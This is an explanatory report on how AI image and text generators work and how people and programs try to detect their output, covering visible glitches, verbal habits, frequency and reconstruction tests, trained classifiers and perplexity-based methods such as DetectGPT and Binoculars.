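# Detecting AI-generated images and text by their missing authorial decisions

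## How generated images and text are made, and what a detector does

Generative AI models can turn a typed sentence into an illustration, a short story or an essay in seconds. Teachers, editors and readers often want to know whether a model or a person made a work. For several years, the usual way to tell was to look for mistakes, such as hands with six fingers or shop signs with letters from no known alphabet.

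Developers now train generators (AI models that produce images or text from a request) to avoid those mistakes. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes how the image company Krea built a separate model to detect extra fingers, malformed limbs and distorted text, and used that model's scores to correct the company's image generator during training. One proposal is that even if these errors disappear, generated work will still contain details nobody decided on, which could distinguish it from human work. To judge that proposal, we need to know something about how a generator arrives at its details and what it means for a test to tell two kinds of work apart.

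### How a language model writes

A language model, the kind of generator behind ChatGPT and its competitors, works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the opening "So long and thanks for", for which their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then samples, drawing one of these tokens at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" comes up 44 times in a hundred. If it draws "all", the program appends the word and runs the model again on the longer text, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats this loop to produce a whole essay, one token at a time.

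A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely words. An explainer from the University of New Mexico describes it as a number that reshapes the probabilities before sampling. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, "all" rises from 44% to 58% and "that" drops from 8% to 2%. At T = 2, they would be 35% and 15%.

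A word in such a text can be there for the sake of a later one. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied rhyming couplets in 23 openly available models. They altered a model's internal state only at the end of the first line, to push it towards a different rhyme. The second line then ended on the new rhyme about as often as most of the models rhymed at all, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

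*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) supports a more sceptical view. In its tests on the Qwen-3 family, only the larger models switched to the new rhyme. They ended on it just as often when the middle of the line was kept from the version with the old rhyme, which suggests that the words leading up to the rhyme did little to prepare for it. Models do some looking ahead, but how much this shapes the words before the rhyme is unsettled.

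### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, the developers mix a picture with random noise and teach a neural network to estimate the noise. The noisy version at step t is

z_t = α_t · z_0 + σ_t · ε

where z_0 is the clean picture (in practice a compressed code for it), ε is the noise, and α_t and σ_t set the proportions of the mixture. The network receives z_t, the step number and a text describing the picture, and estimates ε. Subtracting the estimated noise and dividing by α_t gives a guess at the clean picture.

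To generate a picture, the program runs the process in reverse, starting from pure noise. The network uses the user's text to estimate which part of the image is noise, and the program removes some of that noise. These steps repeat until a picture is left. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same request. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) examined Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which took 28 such steps in the paper's experiments.

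Their study also gives some idea of when details appear during generation. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the generator's internal activity at steps 6, 13 and 21. Half of the test questions were about details the request had not mentioned. For example, the request "capital letter a" produced a dark green letter. The language model could read layout, brightness and viewpoint nearly as well at step 6 as at step 21, but it read textures, clothing, hair and colours much better at later steps. This is consistent with a process that settles the broad arrangement first and the surface later, but doesn't prove it, because a detail might be present in the generator's activity before another model can read it there.

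### What the prompt leaves open

A prompt is whatever the user gives the generator, including words, reference images and earlier conversation. Companies usually put their own text, the system prompt, in front of it to set the model's role and tone. A writer can put just "a man and a dog" in a prompt, but a picture of them has to include much more. It has to show the man's age, build, face and clothes, the dog's breed and size, and what, if anything, they are doing. It also needs a place, weather, a direction of light, a viewpoint, and a style, such as a photograph or a watercolour. A default is whatever the generator supplies where the prompt leaves something open.

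Kasaei and Rohban (2025) use this same prompt in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*. They suggest that a generator may consistently show the man walking the dog on a leash, just as it may always show "a wedding cake" as tall, tiered and white. They sort such additions into objects, attributes and relations that the user never requested. Their position paper gives these examples as illustrations, without counts of how often they occur.

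In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models from four developers five versions of the prompt "Write a story", running each version a thousand times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and a character called Elias in 26.5%. In the opening they quote, Elias has kept the light for forty years and climbs two hundred and twelve steps every night, though the prompt specified neither number. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, so human habit does not explain the pattern.

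Particular defaults can be changed, however. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models under several naming procedures. With no countermeasure, two characters drawn at random shared a name 7.3% of the time. When the researchers banned the usual names, the models repeatedly used other names instead. A procedure that counted the names already used and steered away from them reduced the figure to 0.4%.

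Image generators produce a picture even when the prompt gives them nothing they can use. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) found that Midjourney, a popular image service, produces closely similar pictures for many unrelated prompts with terms it can't interpret.

Some services add a further layer. Krea's system passes a short prompt to a language model, which expands it into the kind of long, dense caption on which the company trained its picture generator. The finished image may then follow a detailed description very closely, although the user wrote six words of it. (Ted Chiang argued in 2024 that a painter makes far more decisions than a prompt could hold, a claim that Spike's *Machina Lucida* disputes.)

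### Training on human preferences

A model that had only learned to imitate its training data would have more varied habits than these. Developers narrow them by training the model further on human preferences. Raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred output a higher score. The developers then adjust the generator so that its outputs score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard form of this training, the generator produces an output y with probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the original probability, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write A or B, and 60% of raters prefer A. The reward gap that matches this split is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With β at 0.1, a common value, the odds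 become 1.5 to the tenth power, or 58 to 1, so the model writes A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that where groups of raters disagree, the majority's choice appears far more often than its share of support.

Raters also tend to favour familiar answers, those to which an untuned model already assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, according to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Sameness is not inevitable, according to the same paper, because fine-tuning on examples can also leave a model more varied than the data it should match.

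Most of the evidence about images comes from Krea, a company promoting its own image model. When launching the model, which it advertises as more adventurous, Krea (2026) wrote that most image models tend to give the user something "polished, safe, and nice". Its engineers reported that they had to reward variety throughout the training of the prompt expander, because the images quickly grew more alike whenever that reward became too small.

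### What a detector does

A detector is a person, a rule or a program that judges whether a work is AI-generated. For text, Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never…*, describes the usual procedure: a text goes in, a score comes out, and somebody uses the score to decide something, such as whether to penalise a student. Between the score and the decision lies a threshold. Suppose a university flags every essay that scores above 0.8. Of 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves, the detector flags 20, which makes its false-positive rate 2%. Of 1,000 generated essays it lets 150 through. Those are its missed cases, 15%. A threshold of 0.9 would spare some of the honest students and let more of the generated essays pass, so either figure means little without the other. (How many of the flagged students are innocent depends also on how common generated essays are.)

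Both rates hold only for the kind of work they were measured on. Pangram, a commercial text detector, advertises an accuracy of 99.98%. The Reuters Institute reports that the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis looked for its weaknesses, which included rhyme, repetition and archaic language, and built 588 AI-generated samples around them. Pangram classified 86% of them as human-written. Mantzarlis still considers it a solid tool for surveying thousands of articles at once, but he worries about its use on individuals.

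Researchers often use AUROC to measure a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random generated work a higher score than a random human one. If three generated texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two human texts score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one generated and one human text. The generated text scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold, because a few human works with very high scores barely lower the AUROC but are the ones that lead to false accusations.

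Macro-F1 measures a detector's final verdicts instead of its scores. It is the average of two F1 values, one for the human class and one for the generated class, each computed as 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Suppose ten of 100 texts are generated. A detector that calls everything human is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is 95% for the human class and zero for the generated class, which gives a macro-F1 of 47%. Another detector catches eight of the ten generated texts and wrongly flags nine of the 90 human ones. It is right only 89% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 76%. Researchers prefer macro-F1 to plain accuracy when the classes are uneven because it gives the small class as much weight as the large one.

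This report is about judging unlabelled works by their content. Some companies label their output with a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which is hidden in an image's pixels, or with a provenance record, such as Content Credentials, a signed history of the file. These labels help only when the maker cooperates by adding them, and only some companies do.

The content of an unlabelled work can offer a detector three kinds of evidence. A glitch is an error that an attentive viewer or reader can see, like the sixth finger. A statistical trace is a measurable regularity that a person may not notice. The surplus of Eliases is one, since a reader of a single story has no reason to find the name odd. The third candidate is the missing decision. The Uncharted Territories newsletter essay *Shallow Intent* describes "visual density without intention density", meaning a picture full of detail that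 nobody chose for a reason. The dog's leash might be an example. It is not an error, so a generator that draws leashes more accurately will still add one. But a human illustrator can also put a dog on a leash without thinking about it.

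## Glitches in pictures and verbal habits in text

A glitch in a work is an error of anatomy, physics, spelling or the like that a person can notice without special tools. For example, a leash that passes through a dog owner's wrist is a glitch.

### Why generators make visible errors

A diffusion model is trained to estimate noise, which does not involve counting fingers or checking where the light comes from. A picture can therefore look right in every small area and still be wrong as a whole. This explains the common types of error, although it is hard to say why a particular hand has six fingers.

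Hands are the best-known case. Training photographs show them from many angles, often gripping something with some of the fingers hidden, so the number of visible fingers varies. A finger is also usually next to another finger, and a generator can draw each one well and still draw too many. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) also lists overlong necks, teeth that overlap the mouth, and body parts that merge between people in a group.

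Small mistakes are easier to see in lettering than in other subjects, because a slight bend that would leave a twig looking normal can make a letter unrecognizable. Many generators also receive the prompt as tokens, which do not directly give a word's spelling.

Objects merge because a typical diffusion model keeps no list of the objects in the scene. It produces areas of colour and texture, and the boundary can disappear where two similar areas meet. In one picture from the study by Kamali and colleagues, the strap of a red backpack merges into the denim jacket beneath it.

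Errors of physics can involve parts of a picture that are far apart. The sun determines the direction of every shadow in a street, a reflection must match the person in front of the mirror, and the parallel edges of a straight road must converge on a single vanishing point. Computer game software calculates these relationships from a three-dimensional model of the scene. A diffusion model has no such calculation built in, so it can produce two shadows that each look natural but point in different directions.

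Viewers need outside knowledge to spot social and historical errors. Kamali and colleagues cite bathing suits at a funeral and Ukrainian servicemen in white shirts and hats that are not commonly part of the uniform. A likely cause is that the training data contain many pictures of weddings and soldiers but few of this army's dress. These errors are the least dependable signs of AI generation, since real people do odd things and users request odd pictures. One of the researchers' examples shows Donald Trump under restraint, which a user presumably requested.

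### How well people spot them

Kamali and colleagues collected 149 real photographs and generated more than 3,000 pictures of similar scenes with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They kept 450 of the generated pictures that did not look generated at first glance. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 visitors to a public website judged pictures "real" or "AI-generated" 749,828 times. In the main phase, visitors correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the real ones. Those averages leave out 72 pictures that more than 90% of viewers identified correctly, so they describe the harder cases.

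Some people were much better than others. Of the 15,205 participants who judged at least ten pictures, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right. Someone guessing at random would do that about 1% of the time.

The website also randomly varied how long each picture stayed on the screen. Accuracy on generated pictures rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five, 80% at ten and 82% at twenty. Accuracy on real photographs stopped rising after five seconds. We would expect this if viewers were searching for errors, because looking longer can reveal a glitch in a generated picture but can't prove that a photograph has none.

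To find out which errors mattered, the researchers labelled the 218 generated pictures that fewer than 80% of viewers had recognised. They also had a language model sort the 34,675 comments in which participants explained their suspicions. A picture or comment could fall under several types.

| Type in Kamali and colleagues | Share of hard pictures | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: lettering, merged or unusable objects | 58.7% | 21% |
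| Anatomical | 51.4% | 61% |
| Stylistic: waxy skin, film-like lighting | 39.0% | 30% |
| Violations of physics | 9.2% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | 5.5% | 4% |

The comparison is rough because the two columns cover different sets of pictures, but it suggests that people check bodies and overlook objects. The effect of viewing time also suggests this. With unlimited time instead of one second, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on pictures with functional errors and by 11 on those with anatomical or stylistic errors. People were right 84% of the time about a picture of three students with malformed fingers, but only 54% of the time about one of a lopsided tennis racket with slack strings.

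The stylistic type doesn't fit well in a list of errors, because real photographs can also show glossy skin or look like film stills, especially after retouching. An excess of these qualities gives generated pictures away, which makes them more like the verbal habits discussed below than like a sixth finger.

Viewers also see fewer glitches when somebody has thrown out the failures. Kamali and colleagues reused 39 of their prompts to generate 482 new pictures, without picking out the best ones. The hand-picked originals were harder to recognise as AI-generated than 84% of the new pictures.

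Pictures without people offer fewer anatomical clues. In April 2025, Högemann, Betke and Thomas showed 104 German-speaking adults pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors for *What you see is not what you get anymore*. The participants recognised 63.7% of the generated pictures as AI-generated, but only 29% of those from the model FLUX.1-dev, which supplied just five pictures. Their written reasons included crooked geometry and unrealistic light, but they often described the newer pictures simply as "too perfect".

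A more recent study, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), tested how people's ability to tell real portraits from AI-generated ones varies with factors such as age and confidence. Participants judged one face at a time from a set of real portraits and counterparts that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 generated in July 2025.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) gave the same kind of test to 19 AI models that can read images. The best models beat young adults, but the portraits were from July 2025, and the result may not hold for the generators of late 2026. Each model also had to give a one-sentence reason for each verdict. The visual cues in those reasons matched the verdict better than they matched whether the picture was actually AI-generated, so a model that cites strange hair may have judged the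 picture AI-generated for some other reason.

### Verbal habits

Generated text can contain glitches too, which are mistakes in the same sense as the sixth finger. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, which volunteers maintain to help editors find undisclosed AI text, lists several. Some drafts arrive with a notice saying that a reviewer has already declined them. Others use Markdown, which marks bold type with asterisks, instead of the notation Wikipedia uses. In 2022 and 2023, some articles included the phrase "as of my last knowledge update".

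Most of the signs that readers talk about are correct English, and good writers use them. They include favoured words such as "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry", the em dash, the pattern "not X, but Y", and groups of three adjectives or phrases. Only their frequency is odd, so a single instance is almost no evidence of AI. Wikipedia's volunteers advise that one or two of the favoured words may be a coincidence, while a large number of them in one edit is among the strongest signs. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro gives similar advice in *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* (2026), which opens with a few lines full of these habits and then reveals that no AI wrote them.

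Verbal habits such as using em dashes are hard to turn into a test for AI-generated text. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for thousand-word essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 10.62 per thousand words and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 9.09, while Meta's Llama models produced none. Eight published essays by human authors averaged 3.23, but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. A teacher who suspected any essay with more than five em dashes per thousand words would catch the typical GPT-4.1 essay, miss every Llama essay, and wrongly accuse the person whose essay had 17.12.

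*The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already* (2026) recommends comparing writers with their own earlier work. Dashes in every paragraph are some reason for suspicion if the writer never used them before, but not if the writer always has. The method requires earlier samples, so it helps a teacher who has kept a student's old essays but not an editor with an anonymous manuscript.

The cause of this habit is uncertain. Freeburg theorizes that models learned it from large amounts of Markdown text, where dashes separate one unit from the next, and carried it over into prose, where the em dash is a legitimate mark. Under this theory, training on human preferences then strengthened or removed the habit, depending on the company. The evidence that the habit began before that training is thin. An untuned Llama model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version produced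 none. The theory is also hard to refute, as Freeburg acknowledges, because it can attribute a high rate to the training data and a low one to later tuning. Other explanations are that the training data include many nineteenth-century books and that raters think dashes look educated.

Em dashes have also become more common in medical preprints since language models came into use, as Czuma found in *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026). A rise across an archive does not show which papers a model helped to write, because some authors choose to use em dashes.

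The construction "not X, but Y" is a slightly more useful clue. People normally use it to correct a belief that somebody holds. Wikipedia's volunteers say that in generated text it can seem to correct a misconception that nobody had attributed to the reader. A reader can therefore check a single sentence by asking whether anybody believed X. The answer is only a hint, since human writers also argue against views that nobody holds.

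### Signs that faded and signs that remain

Visible errors have become rarer as new models have come out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prints four pictures generated from the same prompt, which asked for a person explaining a diagram of cell division in a university meeting room. The first is from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 of March 2022 and the last from Google's Nano Banana Pro of November 2025, and the three later pictures all look more realistic than the first. Lettering improved especially fast. Högemann and colleagues left writing out of their test pictures because the models they had selected could not produce it, but they noted that OpenAI's 4o image model already could.

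The evidence about hands is less direct. In 2024, malformed bodies still appeared in half of the hard pictures that Kamali and colleagues examined. Companies have since trained their models against the fault, as Krea did with its detector for extra fingers. Such training also limits the value of teaching people what to look for. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a half-hour lesson built on 57 example pictures improved the judgement of 32 US government analysts, but the lesson took place in 2024 and covered the generators of that time.

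The standard example of an overused word is "delve," which ChatGPT favored in 2023 and early 2024 but used far less by 2025. The em dash lasted longer. In October 2025, FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quoted the volunteers' guide, which still treated the dash as a current sign. By October 2026 the volunteers had moved it to a list of historical signs. In Freeburg's counts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used 1.43 dashes per thousand words, about a seventh of the rate of the company's earlier GPT-4.1 and less than half the human average.

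The change has worked against writers who stopped using dashes to avoid suspicion. Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI detectors can't solve the problem they were built for* is by a writer who began deleting them about a year and a half earlier for that reason. ChatGPT now avoids dashes too, so the edited prose looks more like ChatGPT's than the original did. Wikipedia's page suggests that text punctuated only with commas and full stops has become suspicious, though another editor has tagged that claim "citation needed".

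As of October 2026, the most common signs the volunteers list for new AI text on Wikipedia include leftover Markdown, disclaimers about which sources were available, and remarks that a subject has received media coverage, with little about what the coverage said. Another is describing connections vaguely, such as saying a person is "associated with" an orchestra but not whether he conducted it or played in it. The page also lists newer words such as "steady", "dependable" and "quietly", and describes "Y rather than X" as particularly common in recent output. Some of these signs depend on Wikipedia's own rules and formatting, so they may not apply to a novel or a student's essay.

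A viewer checking whether a picture is AI-generated in late 2026 would probably do better to study buckles, strings and straps than to count fingers. This inference is based on pictures from 2024, when errors in objects were common and viewers were slow to notice them. Image models that plan before drawing may remove many of these errors too.

### What a glitch shows

A clear glitch can be strong evidence that a picture is generated, because few photographers or illustrators would produce a strap that melts into a jacket. The glitch shows that the generator drew something badly, but not whether anybody decided on that thing. Suppose a novelist asks for a pianist's left hand stretching towards a low note, because that note is central to the chapter, and the hand comes out with six fingers. The novelist decided on the hand, the stretch and the note, but the generator drew the hand incorrectly.

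Artists also distort bodies deliberately. Kamali and colleagues list a woman's abnormally long neck as an anatomical error, but Parmigianino painted one on purpose in his *Madonna with the Long Neck* in the 1530s.

Repairing a glitch does not supply a missing decision. Kamali and colleagues used software that regenerates faulty hands and faces for some of their pictures. Such software can correct the fingers around a leash, but still nobody had a reason to put the leash in the picture. A test of whether people can recognise missing decisions therefore has to use pictures without visible errors, as one art test tried to do.

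## Statistical traces in images and text

An AI-generated image with no visible errors can still differ from a photograph in ways a program can measure. These statistical traces come from how the generator computes its output, so they can remain even after a developer trains the model to draw hands with five fingers. Generated text has them too, mainly in how predictable its wording is.

### Patterns that enlargement leaves in a picture

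Most image generators work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it into a full-size picture. A diffusion model usually removes noise from a compressed code, and a network called a decoder then turns the code into pixels. Each enlargement, or upsampling step, adds new pixels. The simplest method copies the nearest existing pixel, so a row with brightness values 10, 30 and 20 becomes 10, 10, 30, 30, 20, 20. The differences between neighbouring pixels are then 0, 20, 0, −10 and 0. Every other difference is zero, which would hardly ever happen along a row of a photograph.

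Later steps in the generator usually smooth this pattern until it is invisible, but a Fourier transform can still reveal it. The transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole image to fine ones that repeat every two pixels. The result, the frequency spectrum, gives the strength of each wave. A regular pattern may be faint at any one spot, but it repeats across the whole image and so adds up in the spectrum.

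*Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) attributed such patterns in images from GANs (generative adversarial networks), the leading type of image generator before diffusion, to upsampling. GAN designers had already removed the visible grids, but the patterns remained in the spectrum. The patterns became weaker when the generator blurred the copied pixels, giving each pixel a weight of 2 and its neighbours a weight of 1. In the example above, this changes the four middle values to 15, 25, 27.5 and 22.5, and the zeros disappear.

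Compression and resizing damage this evidence. JPEG compression saves space mainly by rounding off the finest waves, which carry much of the pattern. It also works in blocks of eight by eight pixels, which adds its own grid. Shrinking a picture to half its width removes anything that repeats every two pixels. Enlarging a picture by half stretches a two-pixel pattern to three pixels, a spacing the detector may not check.

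Newer generators are even harder to detect. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports that upsampling patterns persist in diffusion models but are weaker. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested published detectors on pictures from 26 generators, all from 2025 or 2026. FreqNet, which analyses the spectrum, caught 33% of the generated pictures and wrongly flagged 22% of the real ones. DFFreq, a newer frequency detector, caught 0.5%. The detector from *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2023), which uses the relationships that upsampling creates between neighbouring pixels, caught 5%. Retraining these three detectors on some of the new pictures raised their accuracy to between 66% and 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. The new generators therefore still leave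 traces, but detectors need training examples to find them.

### Reconstruction tests

A reconstruction test passes a picture through an autoencoder and measures how much the picture changes. The encoder compresses the picture into a much smaller code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. A photograph loses some fine detail because the code has no room for it. A generated picture has already come out of a decoder, so it should contain only detail that a decoder can produce, and it should change less than a photograph does.

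*AEROBLADE* (2024) turned this idea into a detector that needs no training examples. The program encodes and decodes a picture with an autoencoder, then measures the distance between the original and the copy by comparing how an image-recognition network responds to each. A small distance suggests that the picture was generated. The researchers tried three autoencoders on each picture and kept the smallest distance, which was consistently lower for generated pictures than for real ones. The test also worked on Midjourney's pictures, although the researchers had no access to Midjourney's autoencoder.

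Zhou and Wang rebuilt the test and ran it on 800 photographs and 700 pictures from seven older generators. Its AUROC was 0.825 with one image-recognition network and 0.740 with another, so the choice of network alone made a large difference. Strong JPEG compression lowered the higher score to 0.776.

Resizing had a larger effect, and its direction depended on the generator. When every picture was first scaled to a standard size, the test scored 0.911 on BigGAN's pictures and 0.834 on Midjourney's. When the pictures were cropped instead of scaled, the score fell to 0.528 for BigGAN, close to guessing, and rose to 0.989 for Midjourney. A user who doesn't know which generator to expect therefore can't tell which procedure to use.

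These results also cast doubt on the explanation of why the test works. Zhou and Wang used an autoencoder from the Stable Diffusion family, so pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 should have been the easiest to recognise, but they came fifth out of seven. The decoder's limits probably explain part of why the test works, but smooth or simple pictures may also be easier to rebuild, whoever made them.

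A noise test from the same audit was even less stable. It adds noise to a picture and measures how much a network's description of the picture changes, on the assumption that the description changes less for real pictures. With very weak noise, the assumption held for all seven generators. With strong noise, the AUROC for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.149, so when the test compared a real picture with a generated one, it ranked the generated one as more real about 85% of the time.

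The audit also found that the photographs in the test collection were JPEGs, while the generated pictures were PNGs, a lossless format. One version of the reconstruction test seemed to improve from 0.740 to 0.762 when the researchers compressed every image, because compression did less further damage to the photographs, which were already compressed. Saving all the pictures as JPEGs beforehand halved this improvement, and almost all of what remained came from BigGAN. A detector trained on such a collection could score well by learning to distinguish the two file formats.

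### Classifiers trained on labelled pictures

The most common kind of detector is a neural network that learns from labelled examples. For each training picture, it outputs p, its estimate of the probability that the picture is generated. The loss, which measures how wrong the estimate is, equals −ln(p) if the picture is generated and −ln(1 − p) if it is real. For a generated picture, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the network step by step to lower the average loss. Developers don't have to specify which traces the network should use, and afterwards it is often hard to tell which ones it uses.

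To help its network, Ding and colleagues' program first prepares several versions of each picture that bring out fine irregularities. In one, it subtracts from every pixel the average of the three-by-three square around it. In another, it shrinks the picture by half, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves only the finest detail. Other versions show sharp edges and differences between the colour channels. The network summarises how strong these signals are and how much they vary across the picture. A second branch computes the frequency spectrum and averages it over 16 frequency ranges and four directions. The program combines both branches into one probability and classifies the picture as generated if that probability exceeds 0.5.

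Alone, the frequency branch was right 71% of the time and the branch for local detail 81%. Together they reached 88.5%, the best result of the 17 detectors in the comparison. The detector still wrongly flagged about 10% of real pictures and missed about 13% of generated ones, even though it had trained on examples from the same 26 generators.

Without such training, nearly all of the published detectors performed close to chance. Several labeled almost every picture real. AIDE, for example, correctly identified 99% of the real pictures but only 0.1% of the generated ones. After training on 12,660 pictures from the new collection, it detected 88% of the generated ones. Its design was evidently good enough, but what it had learned from older generators did not carry over to the new pictures.

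A detector trained on the new collection also did much worse elsewhere. Ding and colleagues' network was right 70% of the time on DailyBench and 68% on Treasure-37, two other recent collections, and no other detector in the comparison was more accurate on either. It wrongly flagged 26% of the real pictures in DailyBench and 47% of those in Treasure-37. The network had probably learned in part what the real pictures in its own training set looked like, since unfamiliar generators can't explain false alarms on real pictures.

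Compression lowers the accuracy of some detectors more than others. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five detectors, without retraining them, on JPEGs of decreasing quality. Between the highest quality and a quality of 30, accuracy fell from 85% to 71% for DDA, from 91% to 75% for GAPL, and from 92.8% to 90.4% for CuRe, the paper's own detector. When the researchers halved the size of the pictures, GAPL and CuRe stayed above 92%, but DDA dropped to 75%. Many websites and messaging services compress and resize the pictures people upload. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) describes a competition on this problem, with 42 generators and 36 kinds of alteration. Its organisers call the lack of robustness a fundamental and persistent limitation of existing detectors.

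Commercial image detectors may do better than these academic ones. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, tested five automatic detectors on 280 human artworks and 350 generated counterparts. The best was Hive, a commercial classifier, which flagged none of the human works and outperformed DIRE, a reconstruction test that runs a picture through the diffusion process and back. Every classifier did worst on images from Adobe Firefly, then the newest of the major generators. The pictures in that study are now more than two years old, and Ding and colleagues did not test a commercial service, so an editor cannot judge from either study how far to trust a commercial detector in late 2026.

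### Perplexity

Text has no pixels to analyse, but a language model can measure how predictable it is. A model that reads a finished text can compute the probability it would have given to each token, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i )

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability of token i. It is the exponential of the mean negative log probability per token.

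Suppose a phrase has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39, the mean is 1.04, and the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. Replacing two of the tokens with less likely ones, so that the probabilities become 0.5, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.01, raises the mean to 2.42 and the perplexity to about 11.2, roughly four times as high. This is about the perplexity the phrase would have if each token were one of 11 equally likely options.

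Generated text tends to have low perplexity because sampling from a model mostly produces tokens to which the model gives a high probability. A low temperature and training on human preferences both strengthen this tendency. Human writers do not choose words according to the model's probabilities, so they use more words to which it gives a low probability. The simplest text detector therefore flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold.

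A serious weakness of this detector is that it scores text without the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Words like "capybara" and "astrophysics" are predictable given the request but very surprising without it. The passage was less predictable to the scoring model than the average human text, so a simple threshold would have classified it as human.

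### Comparing a text with its alternatives

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid this problem by comparing a text's probability under a language model with that of slightly altered versions. The method assumes that a generated passage already consists of wording to which the model assigns high probability, so most small changes should make it less probable. A human passage wasn't chosen using the model's probabilities, so a change is about as likely to raise its probability as to lower it.

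The program blanks out random pairs of neighbouring words until about 15% of the text is missing, and a second language model fills the gaps. It repeats this to get, say, 100 altered versions. The first model then scores the original and all the alterations, and the program computes

d = ln p(original) − mean of ln p(altered versions)

It divides this gap by a measure of how much the altered versions' scores vary, and flags the text if the result is large. Suppose a generated paragraph has a log probability of −200 and its altered versions average −212, a gap of 12. A human paragraph at −260 might have altered versions that average −259, a gap of −1. The human paragraph is less probable overall, but the method compares gaps rather than overall probabilities. A strange subject lowers the scores of both the original and its altered versions, so its effect on the gap should largely cancel out.

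Mitchell and colleagues' method separated human-written news articles from the output of GPT-NeoX, a large open model of the time, with an AUROC of 0.95. The best earlier method of this kind reached 0.81. The main tests used the generator to compute the probabilities, which is impossible when a company keeps them secret. Scoring a hundred altered versions is also slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) is faster because it examines the probability of each token separately, which makes the repeated scoring unnecessary.

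Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related language models. It divides the surprise that the text causes by the surprise one would expect from a machine writing in the same place:

B = log-perplexity of the text / log-cross-perplexity

The top of the fraction is the logarithm of the perplexity described above. For the bottom, the program compares the two models' full lists of probabilities for the next token at every position in the text. If one model's likely tokens have low probability under the other, the cross-perplexity is high. An odd subject makes both numbers larger, so the ratio stays roughly the same. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a score of 0.73, so the bottom of the fraction was about 3.0. Hans and colleagues count anything below 0.901 as machine text, so Binoculars classified the passage correctly.

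In early 2024, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in several genres with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, without having been trained on ChatGPT's output. It has done much worse on newer models. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested it on texts by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. Its AUROC was 0.84 on essays and 0.82 on creative writing, but 0.55 on product reviews, 0.49 on peer reviews and 0.40 on scientific abstracts. A value below 0.5 means that it tended to rank human texts as more machine-like than AI texts. Fast-DetectGPT did no better overall.

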